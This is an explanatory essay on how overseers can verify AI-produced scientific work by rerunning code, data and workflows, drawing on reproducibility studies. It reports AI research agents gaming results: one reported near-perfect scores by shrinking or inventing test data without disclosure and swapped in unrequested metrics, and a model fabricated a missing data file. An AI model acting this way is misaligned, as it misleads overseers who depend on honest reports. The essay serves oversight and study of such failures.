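# Which kinds of expert work by AI can be checked by rerunning the steps

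## What a rerun compares and what it can show

AI systems now analyse datasets, write scientific software, run experiments and prove theorems, all of which used to need a trained specialist. Someone has to decide whether to accept the result. This overseer, who may be a person, a team or a separate system, will often have too little time to redo the work. The decision is easier if the AI system hands over an artifact along with its answer. An artifact is a file or set of files that a machine can execute or check, such as code with its data, a workflow or a formal proof. A rerun means executing that artifact on the same inputs and comparing the new output with what the AI system reported. Computational scientists adopted this practice for their own papers around 1990, and much of the evidence about its limits comes from them.

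Suppose an AI system reports that the mean of the first column in a data file is 4.6. *Beyond Reproducible Research* (Peng, 2026) uses this example to examine what code adds. An overseer who has only the number can consider whether it is plausible, or get the file and calculate the mean from scratch. The calculation takes three lines of R, a statistical programming language, which read the file, select the column and take the mean. An overseer who has the file and those lines can run them in a second and see whether the result is 4.6. They can also read the code to learn which column it used and whether it dropped any rows first, or edit a line to see whether the answer changes.

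As Peng points out, handing over the code and data doesn't prove anything yet. Someone still has to run the code on the data and compare the output with the sentence in the report, because the number 4.6 doesn't appear in the three lines of code. Peng's remedy is a fourth line that stops the program with an error unless the mean, rounded to one decimal place, equals 4.6. A run without errors then establishes the claim, but only for the data in the file. Rerunning the program can't settle whether "the average patient scores 4.6", because that claim is about people outside the file.

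### One link out of five

In expert work of this kind, someone chooses a question, inputs and a procedure, then executes the procedure and interprets the output. A rerun tests the execution step.

*WaveLab and Reproducible Research* (Buckheit and Donoho, 1995) gives an early example of how hard it is to tell these links apart. A student tells a professor that the professor's idea doesn't work. The professor suggests a variation, and the next day the student reports that it doesn't work either. The idea may be wrong, or the student may have programmed it wrongly, run a good program with bad parameters, or plotted the wrong aspect of a good result. Rerunning the student's program would only produce the same plot, so the professor needs to examine the student's computing environment.

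A successful rerun leaves four questions open, and the first is whether the inputs are right. Some datasets use −99 to mark a missing reading, and a program not written to handle this will average the −99 as if it were a real reading. If a column of a hundred entries contains one such marker and the program computes a mean of 4.6, every rerun will also return 4.6, even though the other 99 entries average about 5.65.

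AI systems have produced worse input problems than a stray marker. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can take a research task from idea to finished paper without human help. Each system had to learn a hidden rule that sorts strings of coloured shapes into accepted and rejected ones. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, which limited the best expected score to 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in a fourth. In those four runs it had cut down the supplied dataset or made up its own, sometimes without disclosing this in the paper. Code that generates its own easy test data will most likely score 100% on a rerun too.

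A rerun also doesn't show the overseer whether the code performs the calculation described in the written account. The two may differ, by mistake or otherwise. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) notes in a footnote that if the source code contains a mistake and a second researcher uses the same code, the results will agree but still be incorrect.

A rerun also can't show whether the procedure fits the question. *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong* (2015) lists confounding from omitted variables, poor study design and missing data among the faults that a perfectly reproducible analysis can have. If doctors gave a new drug mainly to their healthier patients, a program that compares average hospital stays will produce a result that favours the drug every time it runs. Luo and colleagues found a milder mismatch when they told The AI Scientist v2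 to evaluate its methods with two particular accuracy measures. In 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the setting, it used neither and reported something else, such as its training loss. Those figures may well have been correct, but they were not the measures requested.

The last step is drawing a conclusion from the output. A mean of 4.6 should be interpreted differently when the values cluster around it than when most are near 1 and a few are enormous, so Peng wants analysts to write down their expectations about the data as well as their commands. Some of this interpretation rests on tacit judgment that experts can't fully explain as steps.

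The remainder of a piece of work is the set of claims in it that a rerun can't settle. The remainder is small for the column mean, but in a study that also recommends a treatment, it probably includes most of what the reader cares about.

### What the comparison catches

Peng and Hicks (2020) point out in *Reproducible Research* that someone can run code on a dataset without looking at either one, and a match then shows only that the code produces what its authors said it produces. They add that reproducibility is not a check on the validity of an analysis.

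In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how well different checks catch false numbers. Dong built 74 small packages from scientific programs, each with the program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report, and then made a faulty copy of each. In 49 of the copies, the files were inconsistent with one another. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value, with either a thousandfold error or a 5% error, into the log, the results file and the report. An automatic check that traced each reported number back to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent copies and none of the 25 consistent ones.

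That check differs from a rerun, though the two are easy to confuse because both are automatic and compare numbers. It compares the files the overseer has received with one another, and whoever wrote a wrong value into one file could have written it into all of them. A rerun produces a new output and compares it with the report, so doctoring the log would not make a false number pass.

Dong's re-execution did miss four faults, in which the change to a near-zero output was too small for the comparison to register. The comparison used the default settings of a function in NumPy, a numerical library for the Python language. It treats a new value *a* and a reference value *b* as equal when

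|*a* − *b*| ≤ 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁵ × |*b*|

This tolerance is strict for values around 1, where it allows a difference of about one part in a hundred thousand. For very small values, the fixed 10⁻⁸ sets the limit. A true result of 2 × 10⁻¹² and a reported result of 2 × 10⁻⁹ differ by less than 10⁻⁸, so they pass as equal even though the reported result is a thousand times the true one.

A rerun therefore needs an acceptance criterion, a rule for what counts as a match, and the overseer should set it beforehand with the size of the expected output in mind. The National Academies consider it reasonable in most cases to expect results identical to the last bit. They make an exception for cases such as parallel processing, where processors can average the same numbers and get slightly different but equally credible answers. A range of acceptable results makes more sense there, but the Academies recommend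 that researchers choose one only after they understand what causes the differences.

An artifact is also useful to an overseer who never runs it. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether AI-written research contained flaws such as a convenient choice of benchmark or selective reporting of good results. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the code and logs. Logs of this kind form an execution trace, a record of what the AI system actually ran, including attempts it left out of the paper. The model improved by reading these files, without rerunning anything. About a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong, but for flaws of this sort the extra files seem to be more useful than a rerun that reproduces the reported number.

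### Four ways of doing it again

People say "we ran it again" of at least four different acts, and a matching result supports something different in each case.

Rerunning the artifact means running the same code on the same data. If the paper reported a mean of 4.6 and the rerun gives 4.6, the code produces the reported number.

Replaying the model means giving the AI system the same request a second time. It may write different code, pick another column, or repeat the same mistake word for word. Agreement between two replays is evidence that the model is consistent. A replay doesn't use the original artifact, so an overseer who has only replayed the model has not checked whether the first program yields 4.6.

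In an independent re-derivation, someone works out the result their own way, with a new program or on paper. This can expose a coding error that a rerun would repeat. Dong had an AI auditor read the 25 packages with consistent false values, and it flagged 23, usually by doing the calculation itself. In one package, it worked out from the code that a quantity should equal 1 where the report gave 1000. Two of the 23 flags were based on wrong calculations. The packages were also small enough for hand arithmetic, so the result may not hold for larger work. A re-derivation that starts from the same data file also repeats any errors in that file.

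*Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) quotes a 2009 argument by Donoho and several co-authors that the original code is still needed even when others re-derive a result independently. If two independent programs give different answers, the only way to find out why is to compare the code and data in detail, so both sides must have kept them in working order.

Replication means testing the same claim with newly collected data, which none of the other acts involves. It's usually the slowest and most expensive of them. It also needs a looser standard of agreement. Peng and Hicks explain that when two people run the same code on the same data, their results should differ by no more than machine precision, whereas the results of two honest experiments will differ by chance.

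The National Academies define reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. They define replicability as getting consistent results across separate studies of the same scientific question, each with its own data. A rerun that meets its acceptance criterion is a reproduction under the first definition.

Older papers can be confusing because some fields have used the two words the other way round. Barba traces the swap to a 2009 machine learning workshop paper, which justified it with little more than its author's view that it was reasonable. Others in microbiology, immunology and computing picked it up. Political scientists have tended to say "replication" for everything. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results hold up, adopted the swapped meanings in 2016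 and reversed them four years later (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Badges from before mid-May 2020 keep the old wording, so the same badge can mean opposite things on two papers. Even under the new wording, the requirements for a "replicated" badge include independently developed artifacts but don't mention new data, so the badge is closer to re-derivation than to what an epidemiologist would call replication.

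### Claerbout's rule

The practice of rebuilding results by command goes back to Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist whose group turned recordings of seismic waves into images of the rock below. According to Barba, from at least 1990 Claerbout required his students to set up their theses so that a colleague could redo the calculations and figures with a single command. They used a tool called make, which runs a list of commands from a file in order.

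In *CD-ROM versus The Web*, Claerbout and Schwab (2001) wanted people who had left Stanford a couple of years earlier to be able to rebuild the illustrations in their own theses. They listed the author first among those who benefit. If that worked, colleagues and sponsors would benefit more or less automatically. To test this, according to the Stanford Exploration Project's *Preface* to a report from 2000, someone other than the author destroyed and rebuilt each figure marked "easily reproducible" before publication. Figures that took 20 minutes or more to process or needed commercial software were marked "conditionally reproducible", and for those, staff checked only that the commands and source code were there.

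Claerbout's example persuaded Buckheit and Donoho, who worked on wavelets, which are mathematical tools for analysing signals and images. After one 18-hour day of adjusting about 30 figures for an article, they had a few hundred sheets of paper and could not be sure which were the final versions. Another researcher, when asked which settings had produced a published picture, admitted to having forgotten them. So Buckheit and Donoho published the whole software environment along with each article. They condensed Claerbout's thinking into the slogan that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", while the scholarship itself is the software environment and the full set of instructions that generated the figures.

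They also compared a figure published without its software to a theorem announced without its proof. The comparison is a good argument for publishing code, but code is only partly like a proof. Someone who follows a proof, or a machine that checks a formal one, goes through the reasons why the theorem holds. Code, as Peng observes, records what the analyst did to get a result, and it may contain none of the reasons for believing a statement about the data.

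## What code, notebooks and workflows need before they can be rerun

The three lines of R that compute a column mean will fail on an overseer's computer if the data file is missing or in a different folder. They may also run but return a different number, because someone has corrected the file since or because a newer version of the software treats blank entries differently. A different number is harder to deal with than an obvious failure, since the overseer can't tell whether the AI system misreported its result or the two runs used different data or software. To rule out the second explanation, the artifact has to include or precisely specify everything that could change the output.

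### Data, software and hardware

The overseer needs the same version of the data that the analysis used. Missing data was the most common obstacle when Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) tried to rerun published code by hand for *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*. They went through all 1,239 papers that *Nature* published in 2024 and collected 518 code repositories. From these they sampled 19 computational notebooks, which are files that combine code, text and results. They read the instructions, installed the software, looked for the datasets and spent up to an hour per notebook on any remaining errors.

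Of the 19 notebooks, two ran and gave the expected results. Eleven failed because the data files were neither in the repository nor linked from the paper's data statement, and four failed because of missing or incompatible software. The researchers classed the other two as unknown, one because they couldn't find the right file in a very large dataset within the hour, and one because it was still running when the time was up. They stopped sampling once new notebooks no longer produced new kinds of failure, so two in 19 is a poor estimate of the success rate for *Nature* papers, and the causes of failure are more informative.

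A file can also be present but out of date. A checksum guards against this. It is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file will almost certainly change it. Rule, Birmingham and colleagues (2018), in *Ten Simple Rules for Reproducible Research in Jupyter Notebooks*, recommend depositing data with a hosting service that gives each dataset a permanent identifier. If the raw data is too large or too sensitive to publish, they suggest sharing processed versions so that others can rerun the later stages. The overseer then can't rerun the early stages and has to trust that they were done correctly.

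The code also has to find the data. A path such as `/Users/maria/thesis/data.csv` exists on only one computer, but a relative path such as `data/data.csv` works wherever someone copies the whole folder. Kashiwa and colleagues had to change a single path in one of the two notebooks they reproduced, and its instructions explained where.

Most scientific code also depends on libraries written by other people. If the author doesn't list these dependencies, the overseer has to guess them from the code. *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF* (Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues, 2025) examined 296 R projects on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share materials. Thirty-two of the projects were no longer retrievable, and 98.8% of the rest had no formal description of their dependencies. The researchers built software to reconstruct each environment from the source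 code, and about 26% of the code then ran without error.

A list of library names isn't enough to rerun a program, because a new release of a library can rename a function that the program calls by its old name. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every library, including the ones that other libraries need. A container also includes the system software, packaging it with the program and its libraries so that the program runs in the same environment on another machine. Docker is a widely used tool for making containers.

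In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) tested how much containers help when added to existing code. They took 443 notebooks from 116 repositories linked to biomedical papers. Their software worked out which libraries each repository needed, built a container and ran the notebooks in it. Dependencies now installed in 64 of 96 repositories where they had previously failed. But only 59 notebooks ran without errors, and only 15 matched the original in every code cell. Many of the others still lacked a module or a data file, and some needed the author's login for cloud storage.

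Those containers were reconstructed after the fact, though. Where authors had not listed their dependencies, the software could recover library names from the code, but not versions. An AI system that saves its environment as it works records the exact versions, so its containers should rerun more reliably than these did.

Random numbers are another source of differences. Of the 443 notebooks, 114 contained code that can produce a new value on every run, such as a random draw or a reading of the clock. Programs usually generate random numbers with a formula that turns a starting value, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. The same seed gives the same sequence, so a rerun with the saved seed can shuffle the data exactly as before. This works only if the software also stays the same. R changed how its `sample` function picks items in version 3.6.0, so one seed can give different picks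 before and after that release. A program that calls a language model may give different results even with every seed fixed.

Hardware can change the results because computers round after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor that splits a sum across thousands of cores may add the numbers in a different order from a laptop, and the discrepancies can grow in a long calculation. Some code won't run without a graphics processor, so the artifact should include a description of the machine used.

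Since small differences are sometimes unavoidable, the overseer also needs a tolerance. The near-zero values in Dong's packages passed because the tolerance was too loose for numbers of that size, but a tolerance can also be too strict. Hossain, Koop and colleagues (2025), in *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks*, count two decimal numbers as the same if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁹. If that is an absolute difference, large numbers pass only if they match exactly. Near 100 million, for example, neighbouring values in the usual 64-bit format are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, which is already more than the tolerance allows.

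Hossain and colleagues also score each output from 0 to 1 instead of only passing or failing it. For two lists of equal length, for example, the score is the share of positions where the entries agree. These scores help locate where two runs diverge. An overseer who sees a score of 0.98 should still check whether the 2% that changed includes the number in the report's conclusion.

### How notebooks get out of step with their own code

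Notebooks also need a fixed execution order. In Jupyter, the most widely used notebook system, the code is divided into cells. When the user runs a cell, a program called the kernel executes it, and Jupyter displays the output underneath and numbers the cell to show the order in which it ran. The kernel keeps variables in memory so that cells run later can use them. Saving the notebook saves the cells, their outputs and the numbers, but not the kernel's memory.

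Users can run cells in any order, run one several times, or edit and delete cells that have already run. This is convenient for exploring data, but it means that the saved outputs may come from a sequence of steps that the saved file no longer contains. Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, illustrate the problem with three cells:

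```
In [1]:   co = 0

In [3]:   co += 1

In [4]:   co
Out[4]:   2
```

The first cell sets `co` to 0, the second adds 1 to it and the third displays it. The user ran the second cell twice, so the saved output is 2. Anyone who runs the three cells from top to bottom will get 1. The only sign of the extra run is that the cell numbering jumps from 1 to 3.

Pimentel and colleagues call this hidden state, and it can arise without even that sign. Suppose the user runs each cell once, which displays 1, and then changes the second cell to `co += 2` without rerunning it. The cells are numbered 1, 2 and 3, as they should be, but the saved output is 1 and a fresh run gives 2. If the user deletes the second cell instead, the saved output is still 1 and a fresh run gives 0.

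*FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could distort an analysis. A scientist runs a cell that multiplies a table of air pollution readings by 1.8 to correct for a badly calibrated sensor. The scientist then decides that the factor should be 1.85, edits the cell and runs it again. Because the cell overwrites the readings each time, they have now been multiplied by 1.8 × 1.85 = 3.33, and the plot shows the city's air well into the unhealthy range. Running the plotting cell again doesn't help, because the wrong values are still in memory. Someone who reads the saved code will see only the correct factor of 1.85.

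In this case the code is right and the reported plot is wrong. Rerunning the code from an empty memory would produce the correct plot, and the overseer would see that it doesn't match the reported one.

Freund and colleagues built a tool, also called FlowBook, that stops a cell from overwriting anything that it or a cell above it has read. They tried it on 61 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and it flagged 203 cells. For at least 126 of these, rerunning cells changed a visible output. An AI agent then repaired all 203 without human help, using local edits to the code. In the air pollution example, the scientist can fix the problem by storing the calibrated readings in a new column instead of overwriting the old one.

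*Plainbook* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the cells always run in order and each starts from the state the previous one left. This removes hidden state, but rerunning everything after each edit can take minutes or hours in a large analysis. The delay matters much less for a finished artifact, which needs only one complete run before the AI system hands it over. Rule and colleagues advise regularly restarting the kernel and running all cells if the analysis is quick.

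### Attempts to rerun notebooks in bulk

Pimentel and colleagues did the best-known study of how often notebooks work for someone else. They collected about 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub repositories created between 2013 and April 2018, and tried to run 863,878 that stated a Python version and had a clear execution order. They ran the cells in the order of their saved numbers, with a limit of five minutes per notebook. Of these notebooks, about 24% ran without errors and about 4% gave the same results.

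Those figures are now old, and they cover everything from research to homework. Outputs also had to match character by character, so a notebook that printed the current date would fail.

The group later repeated the experiment on 753,405 notebooks with several changes. Their original method reproduced 4.90% of the notebooks it could attempt, and the best new variant reproduced 15.04%. That variant ran the cells from top to bottom, but cell order explains little of the improvement, since running them in their numbered order under otherwise identical conditions gave 14.40%. The new runs also used containers with many libraries already installed, and the comparison ignored harmless differences such as cell numbers. The original 4% was too low, but 15% is probably too high, because the comparison also ignored images and could count two notebooks with completely different plots as a match.

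Installing more libraries did not make more notebooks run to the end. Fewer failed because a library was missing, but more failed because their code was incompatible with a newer version of a library. Lock files would have prevented many of these errors.

Notebooks behind published research also often fail when rerun. Samuel and Mietchen (2023), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, found 27,271 notebooks in repositories linked to 3,467 papers, and tried to rerun 15,817 of those written in Python. They installed all the declared dependencies for 10,388. Of these, 1,203 ran without errors and 879 gave identical results, which is under 6% of the notebooks they tried. Missing or faulty library imports stopped 6,588 notebooks, and missing files stopped another 1,249.

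Almost three-quarters of the notebooks that ran to the end produced matching results, so the main difficulty was getting them to run. A failure to run is weak evidence against the result. An overseer who can't install a library has learned nothing about whether the reported number is right, and should treat the claim as unchecked.

Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025), in *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, argue that earlier researchers were too quick to dismiss notebooks as unusable. Over 81% of the 42,546 notebooks they collected from popular GitHub repositories failed when run as they were. But they classed only 21.3% as beyond repair, and thought the rest either ran already or could run with the right files and libraries.

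Nguyen and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 to attempt some of the repairs. One notebook, a tutorial on a classification method, stopped at its second cell because `Social_Network_Ads.csv` was missing. The model created a file with that name and filled it with suitable made-up data, and all 24 cells ran. That helps someone who wants to learn the method, but it would be no use to an overseer, because a run on invented data can't confirm any number that came from the real data. Nguyen and colleagues were only trying to get notebooks to run, and reproducing the results was outside the scope of their study. An overseer who asks an AI agent to fix a broken artifact should get a list of everything the agent changed, and should check first for replaced data.

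### Workflow engines and provenance records

Larger analyses often consist of separate programs, such as one that cleans the data, one that fits a model and one that draws the figures. Claerbout's students at Stanford used `make` to run such steps in order, and workflow engines do the same job for modern scientific computing. The user declares the inputs, outputs and command for each step, and the engine works out the order. If one step turns `readings.csv` into `clean.csv` and another turns `clean.csv` into `mean.txt`, the engine runs the cleaning step first. If the cleaning program changes, the engine can determine that both steps need to be rerun.

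Snakemake follows make closely. The user asks for a file, and Snakemake works backwards through the rules to find the steps that produce it. In Nextflow, data flows between steps through channels, and each step starts when its inputs arrive. The Common Workflow Language is a shared format for describing tools and workflows, so different engines can run the same description. All three let the author specify a container for each step.

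A workflow is much less prone to hidden state than a notebook. Its steps normally run as separate programs that pass files to one another, so they share no memory where old values could remain. Rule and colleagues suggest exploring in a notebook and then, once the analysis has settled, turning it into a pipeline that runs automatically.

Files left over from earlier runs can still make a rerun misleading. Workflow engines save time by skipping steps whose results seem up to date, and if a step reads an undeclared file, a change to that file won't trigger a rerun of the step. An overseer should therefore run the workflow in a new folder that contains only the original inputs. The Stanford group's test, in which someone deleted each figure before rebuilding it, worked for the same reason.

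Many engines can also save information for a provenance record, which shows what inputs, code and environment produced each output. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes provenance using entities (such as files), activities (such as program runs) and agents (the people or software responsible). A record might show that a particular run produced `mean.txt` from a version of `clean.csv` with a certain checksum, and that an earlier run produced `clean.csv` from the raw readings. With such a record, the overseer can trace a number in the report back to the original data without rerunning anything.

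Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, want Earth science datasets to come with checksums and PROV records, because AI agents now search archives and analyse data with little supervision. They catalogued 28 incidents from four of their own agent systems. In one incident, an agent lost access to a high-resolution version of a climate model, used a different one instead and logged the change. The log was accurate, but the analysis covered a different set of models than intended. A provenance record makes a swap like this visible, but someone still has to decide whether it was acceptable.

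In another incident, an agent found the correct file of grid-cell areas but didn't use it, and no error message appeared. Grid cells on a map of the Earth differ in size, so leaving out their areas can distort an average. A provenance record would not list the unused file among the inputs, and an overseer would probably notice the omission only if they knew the calculation needed it. Provenance records also tend to work backwards from the final outputs, so an overseer who wants to know about abandoned attempts needs the execution trace as well.

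### What a checker can find without AI

Ordinary software can detect many of the faults described so far. Metacheck, a tool for checking scientific papers, has a module that examines a paper's code and data and tries to reproduce the reported results. The module itself uses no AI, according to *Automatic computational reproducibility checks with Metacheck* (2026), a post on the blog The 20% Statistician, though one of the components it builds on can optionally use a language model to sort out which files belong to which study. The faults it is meant to catch include:

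- files that the code loads but the authors didn't share
- file names that no longer match the code
- paths that work on only one computer
- libraries that the code uses but never loads
- reported values that the shared code never computes

The post demonstrates the module on two versions of a paper about a classroom experiment. Students named the ink colour of words, some of which spelled a different colour, such as "red" printed in green. In the good version, the manuscript takes every number from the analysis code. For the bad version, the author typed the results in by hand, included some that the code doesn't compute, and made the code stop with an error before the last analysis. The shared data also contains a value that the researchers in this invented scenario removed before their analysis without saying so.

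An automatic checker can catch these faults because each can show up as an error, a missing calculation or a number that doesn't match. The last one is harder to diagnose. A rerun on the shared data may give a different mean, but that doesn't show that someone removed a value or whether they had a good reason.

Running unfamiliar code is also risky, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. By default, Metacheck runs each script as a separate process that can read every file on the computer and use the internet. For unfamiliar code, The 20% Statistician recommends an option that runs each script in a Docker container. The script then has no internet connection, works on a copy of the repository's files and stops after ten minutes unless the user sets a different limit. Running without an internet connection is also a good test of whether the artifact is complete, because a script that downloads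 part of its data will fail.

### What AI research systems release

Developers of AI research systems usually publish code, but often not the material needed to repeat a particular run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 runnable systems, most of them built on language models. Developers had released code for 20 of them (83%), prompts (the instructions given to the model) for 17 (71%), and seeds or execution traces for only nine (38%).

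The survey's 38% covers systems that released a seed, which helps someone repeat a run, or a trace, which shows what happened in it. The share that released both may be lower.

One coder produced these figures by reading the papers in full. A second coder independently classified ten of the systems, and the two agreed on 90% of the labels for released artifacts. They agreed on only 50% of the labels for how autonomous the systems were, and 60% each for how the systems checked that their ideas were new and whether they disclosed how they had selected results. The second coder worked only from abstracts, so this tests how consistently people apply the labels more than whether the original readings were right. Ding and colleagues advise treating the less certain categories as a rough guide, though the release figures look firmer.

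But the researchers counted what was available and didn't test whether any of the repositories would run. Judging by the record of notebooks, some of the 20 probably won't run without repairs. The survey also covers what developers have released about their systems in general, while an overseer checking a particular result needs the program, data and environment that produced it. A public copy of the system's code may include none of these.

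## What happened when published analyses were rerun

Economists and political scientists have shared their data and code for years because many of their leading journals require it. Other researchers have now rerun thousands of these analyses, along with smaller samples from psychology and health research. Together, these reruns are the largest test so far of how well expert analyses reproduce.

### Starting from the final dataset or the raw data

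The Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to reproduce published social science, finished a two-year project with *Psychological Science*, a leading psychology journal. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report that 67 teams covered 64 of the 146 eligible articles from 2024 and 2025. When the teams started from the authors' final dataset, they fully reproduced 58.2% of articles, partly reproduced 32.8% and failed to reproduce 9.0%. When they started from the raw data, they fully reproduced only 28.4% and failed to reproduce 37.3%.

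Suppose a psychologist runs an online experiment with 500 people, and the raw file has one row for every button press. The psychologist removes people who failed an attention check, drops responses that were too fast to be genuine, averages each remaining person's responses into one score, and saves a final dataset with 430 rows. Rerunning the analysis from that dataset tests the statistics, but it can't show why 70 people are missing or whether the scores average the right responses. To check that, the overseer needs the raw file and the script that cleaned it.

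Authors often leave out the raw data and cleaning scripts. The final dataset was fully available for 74.6% of articles, but the raw data for only 46.3%, and the same was true of the cleaning scripts. Missing files probably explain much of the lower success rate from raw data. The percentages correspond to counts out of 67 reports, so the teams had complete raw data in 31 cases and fully reproduced 19. If all 19 were among the 31, the success rate with complete raw data was 61%. The same calculation for the final datasets gives 78%, so the gap is about half as wide as in the headline figures. An AI system that cleans its own data has both the raw file and the script, so the overseer can insist on an artifact that starts from the raw file.

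The teams also found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of articles. Most of these articles had only minor problems, but 40.5% of them, or about a quarter of all articles, had at least one problem that could affect the estimates, their statistical significance or their interpretation.

Teams fully reproduced 87.5% of the packages that had a clear README (a text file explaining how to use the material), compared with 48.3% of those with an unclear README and 50.0% of those with none. Only 16 packages had a clear README, though, and Brodeur and colleagues point out that authors who write clear instructions may also write better code.

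Some packages appeared to have changed after publication. Most of the material was on the Open Science Framework, whose standard storage lets authors keep editing their files, so a team that found a discrepancy couldn't always tell whether it had been there at publication. A checksum recorded at publication would show whether the files had changed since.

Fifty of the 67 reports covered work with a preregistration, a plan that researchers file before the study. Forty-two of the 50 articles departed from their plans, and 17 of those disclosed none of the departures. Fewer than half of the plans described how the researchers would clean the data, so comparing a plan with its article would often tell a reader little about that stage.

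### How much depends on what the authors share

An earlier study of the same journal had a lower success rate. Hardwicke, Bohn and colleagues took 25 articles from 2014 and 2015 that had earned badges for open data, and could reproduce the target values in nine (36%) without help. They reproduced another six after getting information from the authors that wasn't in the published material.

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) covered more fields in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*. They sampled 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals, and only 144 had data available. For 38 others, the researchers obtained the source data, such as a public survey, and could try to rebuild the dataset. They assessed 143 papers in all.

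They counted a claim as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the paper. For approximate reproduction, they decided in advance to allow a difference of up to 15%, or up to 0.05 for a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. By these rules, 53.6% of papers were precisely reproducible and 73.5% at least approximately so. The rates depended heavily on what the analysts had to work with:

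| What the analysts had | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 88% | 75% |
| The authors' data, but no code | 73% | 43% |
| Source data only | 38% | 11% |

When a paper came without code, the analysts had to write their own from the paper's description. With only source data, they also had to rebuild the dataset. People who share their code may also be more careful, which could explain some of the difference between the rows. The approximate standard is also loose. A p-value that changes from 0.04 to 0.08 passes, even though it crosses the 0.05 threshold that many journals use for statistical significance.

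Even simple methods are hard to reproduce from a description. Linear regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with one or more other variables, is among the most common techniques in statistics. *Challenges in the computational reproducibility of linear regression analyses* (Jones, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample of 95 health papers that used it, all published in *PLOS ONE* in 2019. Sixty-eight papers listed their data as available, but the files for 25 of them lacked data that the regressions needed. The researchers reanalysed three regressions from each of 20 papers with usable data, and could reproduce only eight of the papers.

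Their main difficulty was working out which column in the data corresponded to which variable in the paper. If a paper reports an effect of "physical activity" and the file has columns named `pa1`, `pa_tot` and `pa_cat`, an analyst can only guess which one was used. Some papers also did not report exclusions or adjustments to the variables. Twenty papers is a small sample, but working code would have removed most of these obstacles, because code has to name the columns it uses. Jones and colleagues recommend sharing the code along with a data dictionary, which lists each variable and its meaning.

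Success rates are higher where journals enforce sharing. Brodeur et al. (2026), in another study organised by the Institute for Replication, reproduced more than 85% of the claims in 110 economics and political science articles from journals that require data and code. Teams chose which articles to reproduce, so they may have favoured easier ones. Nearly all of the packages had cleaned data, but only about 30% also had the raw data and cleaning code, so most of these reproductions also started partway through the analysis.

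*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports tests using new data, which none of these projects collected. The tests covered 274 claims from 164 papers published in the same ten years as those in Miske and colleagues' sample. They found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original for 151 claims, or 55.1%. The two samples contain different papers, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but an overseer who took a matching rerun as proof that a finding holds generally would often be wrong.

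### What 3,460 flagged articles mean

All of the projects so far relied on people, which limited them to a few hundred papers at most. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model instead in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*. They downloaded every available replication package (the data and code behind an article) for work published since 2000 in five leading economics journals. The model tried to reproduce the calculations in 4,452 packages and flagged discrepancies with the published results in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

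This doesn't mean that 78% of leading economics papers are wrong. An article enters the count if the workflow flags anything in it or its appendix, and a long paper can report hundreds of numbers. If each number had an independent 0.5% chance of not matching, the probability of at least one mismatch in a paper with 300 numbers would be

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

This is only an illustration, since real errors tend to cluster, but it shows that a very low error rate per number can produce a high error rate per article. Some of the flags may also be the model's mistakes. Schwartz and colleagues use the reproduction step partly to check that the workflow has interpreted the original code correctly, and they are still revising the workflow as they learn from individual cases. The results for appendices are less complete than those for the articles.

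A smaller exercise separated serious errors from other issues. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report by *The Economist*, which worked with a research-verification firm called Refine. The firm randomly picked 100 of the papers that the top five economics journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models reviewed them, and a person then checked for serious errors. The review raised 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. Because the firm reviewed the papers rather than simply rerunning code, its figures can't be used to correct the 78%. They do suggest that an overseer should ask how many issues would change a conclusion before interpreting the total.

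Schwartz and colleagues also used the economics packages to test how much results change when one unit, such as a single person or country, is missing from the data. In 963 of the 1,908 articles they tested, removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. A change that large may not matter if the estimate is close to zero. A move from 0.01 to −0.005 is a change of 150%, but both values may mean "no noticeable effect". Such a change matters more when the estimate is large and the article's argument depends on it. An overseer can check how sensitive a result is by deleting a row of data and rerunning the code.

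The workflow also sped up slow code. In 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster, with similar or better accuracy. Long running times are one reason people skip reruns.

### Who can do the rerunning

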